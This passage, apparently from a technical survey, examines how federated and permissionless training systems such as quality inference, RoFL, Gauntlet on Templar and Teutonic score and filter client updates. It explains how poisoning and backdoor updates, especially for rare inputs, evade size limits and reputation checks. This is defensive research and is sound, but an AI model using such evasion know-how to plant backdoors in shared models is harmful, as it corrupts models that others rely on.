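Most of the scores described so far, including those of FLARE and FLTrust, require the server to read each client's update, but secure aggregation hides individual updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes this as a tension between privacy and what filters need to observe.

Researchers have tried three ways to check updates without letting the server read the originals. The server can infer each client's quality from group results, clients can prove that their hidden updates obey a rule, or clients can send readable updates with random noise added.

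### Three masked updates

Take the three clients from the first example of federated training, whose updates moved a parameter from 2.00 to 2.17. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples. Every pair of clients then agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that clients round their updates to whole numbers and that the sums wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. Here they wrap around at 10,000:

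| Client | Examples × update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | +3,500 and +7,200 | 940 |
| B | 30 | −3,500 and +4,150 | 680 |
| C | −100 | −7,200 and −4,150 | 8,550 |

The three received numbers add up to 10,170, which wraps around to 170. Dividing by the 1,000 examples gives 0.17, as before. But the server can no longer tell that client C pulled in the opposite direction, because the right masks could turn any contribution from C into 8,550.

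The masks also hide cheating. If C adds 1,000 to its number, the parameter moves by 1.17 instead of 0.17, and the server can't tell which client caused the difference. The server still knows which clients took part and can test the combined model.

### Quality inference

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, showed that this is enough to rank clients by data quality. After each round, the server measures how much the model's accuracy on its own test data has changed. It then applies three rules, named after the film *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*:

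- If a round improved the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- In that case, everyone in the previous round loses a point.
- If a round made the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Improvements normally shrink as training proceeds, so a round that beats its predecessor suggests that the earlier group contained bad data. Suppose there are five clients, two of them train in each round, and client 5 has wrong labels:

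| Round | Clients | Change in accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | +10 | none |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | +2 | none |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | +6 | 1 and 4 gain, 3 and 5 lose |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | −1 | 2 and 5 lose |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | +3 | 3 and 4 gain, 2 and 5 lose |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | +4 | 1 and 2 gain, 3 and 4 lose |

Client 5 ends with −3, the lowest score. After five rounds, client 2 had −2 only because it had trained alongside client 5, and it needed another round with a different partner to recover. Clients 3 and 4 lost a point in round 6 although they had done nothing wrong. These undeserved losses should affect all clients about equally over time, but only if clients take part often and in changing groups.

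Pejó and colleagues ran 100 rounds with groups of three sizes, two image datasets and two types of model. In one test, a single attacker pushed the model in the wrong direction whenever the server selected it. The ranges below cover the four combinations of dataset and model:

| Clients | Selected per round | Average appearances | Average honest score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 | −3 to −5 | −28 to −31 |
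| 25 | 5 | 20 | −5 to −7 | −11 to −26 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | −8 to −10 | −10 to −15 |

The gap shrank because clients in the larger populations took part less often and each one's update was a smaller part of the sum. With 100 clients, a free-rider that sent an empty update scored better than the average honest client in two of the four combinations.

Going from two clients per round to ten makes one client's effect on the result five times weaker. Averaging over $n$ rounds reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so if the noise in each round stays the same, the server needs roughly 25 times as many appearances by that client to be equally sure. If all the noise comes from differences between clients, larger groups partly average it out, and roughly five times as many are enough. In the experiments, clients in the largest population had only a quarter as many appearances.

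For phones, which take part only a few times and among thousands of others, the method is hopeless.

Pejó and colleagues gave all clients IID data apart from the wrong labels, so they did not test whether the rules would penalise a hospital with unusual patients. As with the checks on readable updates, whether they did would depend on the server's test data. Pejó and colleagues also regard the inferred ranking as a privacy leak, "a bug, rather than a feature", and suggest hiding who took part in each round, which would make the scores impossible to compute.

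### Overlapping groups

Quality inference compares rounds with different participants, so it does not work in a hospital consortium where every member takes part in every round. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solves this by dividing the clients into overlapping groups within each round. Each group runs secure aggregation separately, and the server tests the resulting group models.

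The groups come from FedGT, an earlier method based on medical group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples so that it can run fewer tests. In one illustration, five clients form three overlapping groups: clients 1, 3 and 4; clients 2, 4 and 5; and clients 1, 4 and 5. If only the first group's model is bad, client 3 is the likely culprit, because it belongs to no other group. If the first and third are bad, client 1 is the likely culprit. Each client has its own pattern, so three tests can identify one bad client out of five. Two bad clients can produce a misleading pattern. For example, clients 1 and 2 together would spoil all three groups, as would client 4 alone.

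FedGT tested the groups in one round. Xhemrishi and colleagues instead form new groups in every round, apply the rules of quality inference to all pairs of groups in the same round and in neighbouring rounds, and add up the points. They simulated 15 clients over 20 rounds. With five attackers that had falsified labels, the F1 scores for detecting them were:

| Data | Groups, best single round | Groups, all rounds | Cosine similarity of readable updates |
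|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Skin images, non-IID | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The group method did better than the cosine check on non-IID data, even though it had no access to individual updates. The cosine check compares each client's update with the combined update, which penalises honest clients whose updates differ. The group method instead tests models on outside data. However, its results varied a lot between runs, and its F1 averaged 0.72 with only one attacker on the Dirichlet split.

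Detection was close to its best after about seven rounds with IID data, but took eleven rounds to pass 0.7 on the Dirichlet split. Hospitals that take part in every round complete that many rounds quickly, while most of the Stack Overflow users in the earlier example would never take part twice.

Publishing several overlapping sums also weakens the protection. In the five-client illustration, if the server also learned the sum of all five updates, it could add the sums of the first two groups and subtract the total to get client 4's exact update. Xhemrishi and colleagues choose groups so that no such combination isolates one client's update within a round. They acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken late in training, when a client's models hardly change from one round to the next and the server can combine sums from different rounds.

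### Lowering everyone's score after a bad round

*Fast, Private, and Protected* also works with group results but needs no test data on the server. Before each round, some clients measure the shared model's loss on their own data and report it. If the average loss is more than 25% higher than the last approved model's, the server discards the new model, restores the old one and multiplies the reputation of each client that trained in the bad round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the reputation of each client that took part by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. The server is more likely to consider clients with higher reputations for the next round.

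One good round is enough to recover from one bad one, since 0.85 × 1.2 is slightly more than 1. An attacker whose rounds all fail drops to about 0.05 after 18 of them. For a client with a mixed record, the break-even share of bad rounds $f$ satisfies

$$0.85^{\,f} \times 1.2^{\,1-f} = 1, \qquad f \approx 0.53$$

The main experiment had one attacker and 11 honest clients, and six of the 12 clients trained in each round. Under random selection, an honest client would share about 45% of its rounds with the attacker, which is below the limit. The attacker's reputation settled around 0.05, while honest clients' stayed at 0.85 or above. Accuracy reached nearly 80%, about the same as without an attack.

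More attackers would make this harder. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten places per round, honest clients would share about 63% of their rounds with at least one attacker, as calculated earlier. If all those rounds failed, honest clients' reputations would also fall, but more slowly than the attackers'. After 20 appearances, an attacker's reputation would be about 0.04 and a typical honest client's about 0.5. Attackers would then be selected less often, so honest clients' reputations could recover.

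The scheme also depends on clients reporting their losses honestly. If eight clients report a loss of 1.0, a ninth can trigger a penalty for an innocent group by reporting anything above 3.25. The scheme also misses gradual damage because it compares each new model with the last approved one. Four rounds that each raise the loss by 20% would double it and leave everyone involved with a perfect reputation.

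### Proving that an update is small

A client can also attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a rule. The proofs about training discussed above concern where an update came from, whereas these concern only the numbers in it. The usual rule is a limit $B$ on the update's length:

$$\|\Delta_k\| = \sqrt{\Delta_{k,1}^2 + \Delta_{k,2}^2 + \dots} \le B$$

In a plain average of $m$ updates, a client can then move the model by at most $B/m$. If clients multiply their updates by their number of examples, the limit must apply to the product, or a client could get around it by claiming more data.

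*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds such proofs to single-server secure aggregation. Each client commits to its masked update and proves that the values inside stay within the limit. The server checks the proof and also checks that the masks cancel, which prevents the cheating in the three-client example.

The limit on update size has to shrink as the model improves, because honest updates get smaller. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median of the update sizes that clients report. Clients don't have to prove these sizes, because a few false reports hardly change the median. An honest client whose update exceeds the limit scales it down before sending it. This treats a hospital with unusual patients better than most filters do, because its update still counts and keeps its direction.

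Later systems mainly made the proofs more efficient and the process harder to disrupt. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions. The first detects an invalid update but then has to abandon the round, so a single cheating client could block training indefinitely. The second removes the invalid update and continues, but needs more exchanges between server and clients as the number of clients grows. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) also removes invalid updates and continues, but needs only three exchanges, however many clients there are.

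*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) instead splits each update between two servers that must not collude. Its check uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, so a large update could appear to have zero length. For example, if numbers wrap around at 10,000, then 100² counts as zero. *PINE* rules this out and enforces the limit on length exactly.

### What a size limit stops and lets through

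Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and on CIFAR-10 with 40. A single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by sending an oversized update if there was no limit on update size. A suitable limit stopped every such attempt, including attacks designed with the limit in mind.

When an attacker took part in every round, backdoors for common inputs, such as green cars, still succeeded less than 10% of the time, because honest clients' updates kept correcting them. But few honest clients have examples of rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style, so their updates seldom correct what the model learns about those inputs. Backdoors for rare inputs reached 50% success after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10, even though every update stayed within the limit.

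A tighter limit would not solve this. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a model has to memorise rare examples to handle them well, so a limit strict enough to stop these backdoors would also stop it from learning uncommon but genuine data. The hospital with unusual patients needs the model to learn such data. The two hospitals' updates can have the same length, so a size limit cannot distinguish them.

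An attacker with a few phones among millions would struggle to take part in every round, but a hospital normally does. A limit on update size therefore protects cross-device training better than cross-silo training. The limit also loses its effect when one party controls many clients. In the digit experiments, a backdoor for common inputs succeeded more than half the time once attackers made up about 27% of the clients in each round.

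### Richer checks on hidden updates

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) goes beyond size limits and enforces any public rule that can be written as additions and multiplications, including the comparison in FLTrust. Each client splits its update into shares and gives one to every other client. A small group of clients can learn nothing from its shares, but together the clients can verify a proof that each update follows the rule and add up the valid updates. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a model trained on MNIST using EIFFeL was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

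Malicious updates that obey the rule still enter the sum. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that every honest client passes the check. They reason that an honest client that would fail has no incentive to take part, since it can run the public check itself beforehand. In the earlier FLTrust example, the hospital with unusual patients got a trust score of zero, so a rule that required a positive score would exclude it.

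Some checks need other clients' data. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) has clients share part of their data in secret form among several computers, which can jointly compute on it without any of them seeing it. The computers test each hidden update on data from $2m+1$ randomly chosen clients, where $m$ is the maximum number of malicious clients, so honest clients form the majority. This removes the need for public reference data and lets the test data change as new clients join. But if $m$ is three, the test uses data from only seven clients, and if none of them treats patients like the unusual hospital's, that hospital's update may still do badly.

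In *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), several servers group hidden updates by similarity and average each group separately. Honest clients can then get a good model even if most clients are malicious, as long as most servers are honest. But a grouping mistake can expose an honest client's update as well as reduce its model's accuracy. If the client is grouped only with attackers, they can subtract their own updates from the group's result and recover the client's. A hospital with unusual patients would be at particular risk, because its updates resemble nobody else's.

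### Scores under privacy noise

Secure aggregation hides single updates but does not limit what the sum reveals. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise. In the local version, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, so the server can read every update but cannot fully trust what it reads. A noise method $M$ satisfies local differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $y$,

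$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The definition applies to any two inputs, including an honest update and a poisoned one, so it limits how well any score can distinguish them. Suppose 10% of clients train on falsified labels but add the noise as agreed. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one noisy update can change the odds that its sender is malicious by a factor of at most $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$. Even the most suspicious update raises the probability from 10% to only about 11%, whatever formula the server uses.

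A longer record helps, because after 20 rounds the odds can change by a factor of up to $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, which raises the probability to at most 45%. But those 20 rounds reveal just as much about honest clients. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that clients have a limited privacy budget, and that the server can't easily ask them to rejoin once they have used it up.

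Added noise distorts direction-based scores most in large models. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the common method of limiting the length of each example's contribution and then adding noise to every parameter in proportion to that limit. If an update has length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each of 10,000 parameters, the noise has a length of about 100. After the noise is added, two identical updates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 on average, with random variation of about 0.01, so the server could not tell them from two opposite updates.

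The noise also makes it easier for attackers that don't add it to hide. The server has to accept updates of length 100, so a malicious client can send a poisoned update of that length with no noise in it. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that for certain statistics, $m$ corrupt users out of $n$ can shift the result by at most an amount proportional to $m/(\varepsilon n)$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore raises this limit tenfold. Noise can also hinder attackers, because those that have to add it blur their own poisoned updates.

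Theory suggests that better filters won't remove the problem. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) found that for a simple class of training problems, the error with both protections grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{T\,b^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps, $b$ the batch size and $\delta$ a small allowed chance of weaker privacy. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need 100 times as many steps, or batches ten times as large, to keep the same error. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also finds an unavoidable term that reflects a conflict between the two goals.

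### Combinations that researchers have demonstrated

Checking updates before adding noise avoids much of this difficulty. In *PRECAD* (2021), clients split each update between two servers, which check that it is within the size limit without seeing it. Differential privacy limits what the sum of the updates reveals.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for anyone to verify that the server excluded outliers as promised, without seeing the updates. This hides the updates from outsiders but not from the server, which reads every one. The paper leaves out secure aggregation, which would hide individual updates from the server, because combining it with verifiability and robustness was too much for one article.

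*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) comes closest to giving a reputation to clients whose updates and identities are both hidden. Each client proves that it is registered and uses a new pseudonym in every round. If an update fails PINE's size check, or a client submits twice, a committee can link the fault to earlier ones by the same unknown client. After a fixed number of linked faults, a second committee can help reveal the client's identity.

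| System | Hidden from the server | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Xhemrishi and colleagues | single updates, but not group sums | data quality, over several rounds |
| *Fast, Private, and Protected* | single updates | whether a client's rounds tend to fail |
| Lycklama and colleagues, Bell and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | single updates | size |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | single updates | any public rule about one update |
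| Choi and colleagues | single updates, with several computers | accuracy on other clients' data |
| *MUDGUARD* | single updates, with several servers | similarity to other updates |
| *PRECAD* | single updates, with noise protecting the sum | size |
| Mishra and colleagues | single updates and identities, with two servers | size, duplicates and repeated faults |

Mishra and colleagues timed the cryptography in VeilFL but did not train a model with it, and they leave harmful updates within the size limit and clients that register several times out of scope. VeilFL deliberately keeps accepted updates unlinkable, so it counts only faults. In the beta formula, the server can learn a client's number of bad rounds $s$ but never its number of good rounds $r$. A hospital with three accidental faults in a thousand rounds therefore has the same record as one that failed three times out of three.

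## Checks in systems that run with real participants

Most of the checks described so far have run only in simulations and prototypes. The software that organisations can install for real federated training includes few of them. Chen and colleagues compared 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and list a defence against poisoning for only three:

| Use | No defence listed | Defence listed |
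|---|---|---|
| Real deployments | FATE (WeBank), MindsporeFL (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedML (University of Southern California) | IBM FL (Krum), FedScope from Alibaba (Krum, Bulyan and others) |
| Simulations only | TFF (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib | Flower (Krum and Bulyan) |

Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to choose a group of updates, then averages each parameter after dropping the most extreme values.

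Privacy gets more attention than protection against malicious clients. All 14 platforms offer at least one way to protect privacy, and seven offer secure aggregation. The two kinds of protection can conflict. For example, IBM FL lists both Krum and secure aggregation, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Krum has to compare.

Chen and colleagues say the defences are missing because they are complex and need extra computing power and infrastructure. But a list of features doesn't show which checks operators use, since some may have written their own and others may never have switched on the ones they have.

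### Control over who takes part

Phone and hospital projects rely mainly on controlling who can join. Google's older keyboard system used attestation to keep out fake phones. A hospital consortium knows who its members are and can bind them by contract, audit them and expel them.

These measures give the server little information about any particular update. A genuine phone can hold mislabelled examples, and a hospital can sign a contract in good faith without knowing that its scanner is faulty. But a contract can require the hospital to let someone inspect its scans, and testing its updates can't provide that access.

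### Strangers who train for pay

Some projects that train language models let anyone join, without a contract or an inspection. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system for such a project. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in a digital currency called TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets" that each pay for a different kind of work, and the subnet that used Gauntlet was called Templar.

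This is not federated learning in the strict sense, because the training text is public and the clients have no data of their own to protect. But the project faces the same problem of judging updates from machines that it does not control. A party called a validator does the judging. Each round works as follows:

1. The validator assigns each client its own portion of the training text.
2. The client trains on it and uploads its update to cloud storage within a short time window.
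3. The validator runs cheap checks on a large number of clients.
4. It picks a few clients at random and tests how their updates affect the model.
5. It revises the scores, and all clients apply the combined update of the top-scoring clients to their copies of the model.

Gauntlet lets clients deviate from the training program. A client may process more text than it was given or adjust the training settings, and it earns more if this produces a better update. A check based on cryptographic proof of training would reject such improvements, because it verifies that the client carried out the prescribed steps.

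### The change in loss

For a client $k$ with update $\Delta_k$, the validator measures how far the update lowers the loss of the shared model $w$ on some text $D$:

$$\text{gain}_k(D) = L(w, D) - L(w + \beta\,\Delta_k,\ D)$$

The factor $\beta$ shrinks the update before the test. A single client's update is noisier than the average of many, so at full strength it can overshoot and look harmful even when it is useful.

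This is the reference-data test from the section on data quality, but with better reference data. The validator draws a fresh random sample from the same text that the clients train on, which avoids the risk that its own collection leaves out a minority found in only one client's data.

Lidin and colleagues found that the gains were too erratic to compare over time, because the same client, working in the same way, could get very different results in neighbouring rounds. The ranking of clients within a round was more reliable, and clients that processed more text usually ranked higher. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested clients and feeds the ranking into a rating system built for games.

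### OpenSkill ratings

*OpenSkill* (Joshy, 2024) presents a rating system for online games with many players or teams, whereas chess ratings were designed for two players at a time. Each player has an estimated skill and an uncertainty, and both change after every match. A result changes a newcomer's rating more than that of a veteran whose skill is well established.

In Gauntlet, each round of testing is a match. If five new clients start with the software's default skill estimate of 25, their estimates after one match under the recommended model are about 27.7, 26.8, 25.7, 24.1 and 20.7, from first to last place. The last client's estimate falls by more than the first client's rises because the last client has lost to all four others.

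Joshy used the ratings to predict the winners of matches in the game Overwatch. The predictions were right 88% of the time when every player needed at least two matches in the data, and 71% of the time when one was enough.

Ranking makes the scores steadier but discards the size of the differences between them. Lidin and colleagues write that a harmful update gets a very negative loss score, which lets the system reduce a malicious client's weight quickly. However, the rating uses only the order, so a client that wrecks the model loses the same 4.3 points as an honest client that narrowly comes last.

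### Assigned text and random text

A client could get a good rating without training, because clients can read one another's uploads. It could copy a good update and submit it as its own, or register several times and submit the same update under each name.

Gauntlet's test for this compares the client's gain on its assigned text with its gain on random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so a client that did its work should show a larger gain on its own portion. A copied update comes from someone else's portion and should do about equally well on both. The validator records +1 if the gain on the assigned text is larger and −1 if it is smaller, and keeps a moving average:

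$$a_k \leftarrow \gamma\,a_k + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{gain}_k(D_k) - \text{gain}_k(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

A client that passes 90% of these comparisons has an average near 0.8, while one that ignores its assigned text passes about half by chance and has an average near zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second client's score would typically vary by about 0.2 above or below zero, so the validator needs many comparisons to judge a client reliably.

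The test shows that an update reflects the assigned text, but not that a separate machine produced it, since one powerful machine could train on several clients' portions.

A federated server cannot use this test on hospitals. It would need to know which scans each hospital should have trained on, and to measure the model's loss on those scans itself.

### Cheap checks for many clients

Testing an update on text takes a lot of computing, so the validator does it for only a few clients. For many more, it checks whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the client is working with the current model. Each client sends two values from each block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy:

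$$\text{sync score} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|w_i^{\text{validator}} - w_i^{\text{client}}\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of values and $\alpha$ is the step size. In this system, every round moves every parameter up or down by exactly $\alpha$, so a client that missed one round gets a score of 1. A client fails the check if its score is above 3.

Lidin and colleagues describe the score as a rough measure of how many steps a client is behind. The score can be much too low, because if a parameter moves up in one round and down in the next, the two steps cancel. If the movements were completely random, a client could miss about 14 rounds before its average score rose above 3. The check also doesn't show whether a client trained, because a client can keep its model up to date just by applying the combined updates.

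Failing any of these checks multiplies a client's assigned-text score $a_k$ by 0.75, so five failures reduce a score of 0.8 to 0.19. The validator always includes the current top clients in the checks, so a top client that goes silent drops out quickly.

### One round of scoring

The final score is the client's OpenSkill rating multiplied by $a_k$. Payments depend on how far each client's score $s_k$ is above the lowest one:

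$$\text{share}_k = \frac{(s_k - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_j (s_j - s_{\min})^2}$$

Suppose there are only five clients, all with a rating of 25 and an assigned-text score of 0.50, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The validator tests all five, using the skill estimate as the rating:

| Client's conduct | Gain, random text | Gain, assigned text | New rating | New $a_k$ | Final score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
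| Trained on extra text | 0.012 | 0.020 | 27.7 | 0.55 | 15.2 | 50% |
| Trained as instructed | 0.008 | 0.013 | 25.7 | 0.55 | 14.1 | 38% |
| Trained on an outdated model | 0.003 | 0.006 | 24.1 | 0.44 | 10.5 | 8% |
| Copied another client's update | 0.011 | 0.010 | 26.8 | 0.35 | 9.4 | 4% |
| Sent a harmful update | −0.400 | −0.410 | 20.7 | 0.35 | 7.3 | 0% |

The copied update came second on random text, but the client that submitted it dropped to fourth because the update did worse on the text the client was supposed to use. The client with the outdated model failed the sync check, which cut its $a_k$ from 0.50 to 0.375 before the comparison raised it to 0.44.

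Lidin and colleagues square the differences to encourage a participant with ten graphics processors (GPUs) to run one strong client instead of ten weak ones. This works only if combining the machines puts one client at least 1.4 times as far above the minimum as each of two separate clients, which is what it needs to earn as much as both together. In the table, the client that trained on extra text is only about 1.2 times as far above the minimum as the one that trained as instructed, so two ordinary clients would earn more. The incentive grows if the better client keeps winning and its rating rises further above the others.

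### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Templar used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Validators tested five clients in each round, and the combined update gave equal weight to the 15 highest-scoring clients. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet, reports 84-second rounds and about 200 GPUs.

If each GPU was a separate client, the validator tested a given client about once every 40 rounds, or once an hour. Each client would have had about 500 tests over the whole run, far more than any phone could accumulate. But a client that had stopped training could still upload worthless updates in the right format for about an hour between tests. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its assigned-text score would take about seven tests, or six and a half hours, to fall by half. Its rating would fall too, so it would probably leave the top 15 sooner.

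The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and they were within half a point of each other on two other tests. The two models may not have trained on the same amount of text, though. The conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the clients processed somewhere between 100 and 200 billion. The exact figure is unknown because clients could process as much as they liked.

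Lidin and colleagues also simulated three clients: an ordinary one, one that processed twice as much text, and one that was three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them. None of the simulated clients was malicious.

### Misconduct on Templar

Learn Bittensor describes real clients that copied other clients' updates, and others that earned a good score and then switched off their machines. The assigned-text test and the lightweight checks target these two forms of cheating.

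The most serious incident happened on a Christmas Day, when someone discovered that updates with very large values could disrupt the whole subnet. The developers worked for 48 hours to fix it.

Gauntlet's scores were poorly suited to stopping oversized updates, because such an update can do its damage before the validator next tests the client. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Every parameter moves by a fixed step, but one client can still decide the direction. If 14 clients send +1 for some parameter and one sends −100, the sum is −86 and the parameter moves down. Gauntlet therefore rescales all updates to the same length before combining them, as FLTrust does.

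Learn Bittensor also warns that clients running only the standard software do not earn enough to stay registered. A low score on Templar could therefore mean a client was honest but uncompetitive. Dropping such clients makes sense in a contest with limited prize money, but a consortium that did the same would lose its small clinics.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run with Gauntlet. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, and a round took about 21 minutes.

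The scoring was largely the same. The validator still compared assigned and random text, but the portions assigned to different clients could now overlap. It also scaled each update relative to the median length, so no client could dominate with an unusually large one.

On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model, so about 31% of submissions went unused. Each round had room for 20 contributors, and about three places stayed empty on average, so the checks probably rejected some submissions even when there was room. The report lists failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for exclusion but does not give a figure for each, so the 31% cannot be read as the share of clients that were malicious.

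At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. The report treats this as a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one participant can also hold several identities, so the true number could be lower. Holding several identities is expensive, because each one needs a steady supply of updates that took eight powerful processors to compute.

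The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

The run shows that strangers can train a large model together when they have lasting identities, get paid for good work, and use public text that a validator can test them on. But it doesn't show how well the checks catch attackers, because the model might have turned out equally good whether Gauntlet stopped 50 saboteurs or nobody attacked. The operators could measure this by adding their own clients that misbehave in known ways and counting how many the checks catch.

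Like other tests on reference data, the ratings and benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds to a rare phrase. Payment may deter saboteurs less than it deters cheats, because a saboteur who wants to plant a backdoor can do useful work, collect the reward and accept a slightly lower rating.

### From scoring clients to testing whole models

After the run, Templar switched to a contest for faster training code. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, participants submitted programs, and validators ran them on standard hardware to measure their efficiency. The winner received about 5% of the usual payments, and the subnet destroyed the rest. If anyone gamed the contest, the subnet destroyed all of the payments. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that participants "broke" the first version within a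 day and the developers had to replace it. The contest was separate from the training runs, but it shows how quickly paid participants look for weaknesses in a scoring rule.

In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone and suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves, who had also worked on Gauntlet, denied that he could suspend payments.

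The dispute concerned the network's management, not the accuracy of the scores, but reputation systems still depend on whoever runs them. In Bittensor, several validators can combine their scores, and they put up deposits that they can lose for dishonest behaviour. In Gauntlet, however, the validator with the largest deposit alone chose which clients' updates went into the model.

Within days, Steeves rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. The new system does not combine updates from many clients. Each participant downloads the current best model, improves it in any way it likes, and submits the whole model as a challenger. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how the validator compares the two:

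1. It selects test passages using a code from the blockchain that depends on the submission, and measures both models' loss on the same passages.
2. It calculates the improvement on each passage.
3. It draws 10,000 random samples from these improvements, with repetition, and calculates the average of each sample. The spread of the averages shows how much of the result could be luck.
4. It accepts the challenger only if a cautious estimate of the average improvement, at a significance level of 0.001, is above 0.0015.

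Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won. If the statistical test works as intended, luck should account for at most about two of these wins. The best model, which has only 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

This approach does not need a reputation score, because the validator tests every submission thoroughly before using it. A newcomer with a better model wins immediately, even against a client with a long record. The approach would suit a few hospitals better than thousands of phones, since each submission requires its own test on a large sample. The hospitals would still need reference data that represented all their patients.

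A win shows only that the loss fell on the test passages. The best model was the 191st winner, so 12 later winners passed the test without producing a better model. The mix of test data changed during the competition, which may explain this. Participants also chose their own training data, which cannot be determined from the test. Backdoors are a greater concern than under Gauntlet, because the winner supplies the entire model instead of one fifteenth of an update, and every later challenger starts from it.

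### Screening participants at the door

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, took an approach closer to that of the phone projects. They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with the help of 330 contributed computers, most with consumer graphics cards. Each computer held only one of the model's seven slices, so a faulty computer could corrupt both its own slice and the intermediate results that passed through it.

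A service called the Authorizer decides who may join. It can check four things:

- whether the computer has enough memory and a fast enough connection;
- whether it runs an unmodified copy of the training software;
- whether the other computers can reach it;
- whether its owner has logged in with an identity that the operator can ban.

Avraham and colleagues prefer to screen computers before they join, so that bad ones never get to disrupt training. The check for unmodified software has the same purpose as attestation on phones. Its usefulness depends on how hard it is to fool, because the owner of a home computer controls everything that runs on it.

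Approved computers receive a signed digital pass, which they show to one another when they connect. Each pass expires soon, so the operator can remove a computer by refusing to renew its pass. The system also drops any computer that fails to complete two out of three consecutive rounds of averaging, which detects poor connections but not poisoned parameters.

The operator kept the most sensitive jobs on its own machines, which ran the first and last slices of the model and calculated the averages. Contributors could only send in their parameters and receive the result. The loss stayed close to that of a conventional training run, even though computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each contributed computer joined about twice on average, so many probably left and came back. Their owners had to log in, so the operator could recognise them when they returned.

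## What the checks cost

Checking clients uses up five kinds of resources, and different parties pay for them:

| Cost | Who bears it | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Server computation | the operator | testing updates on reference data |
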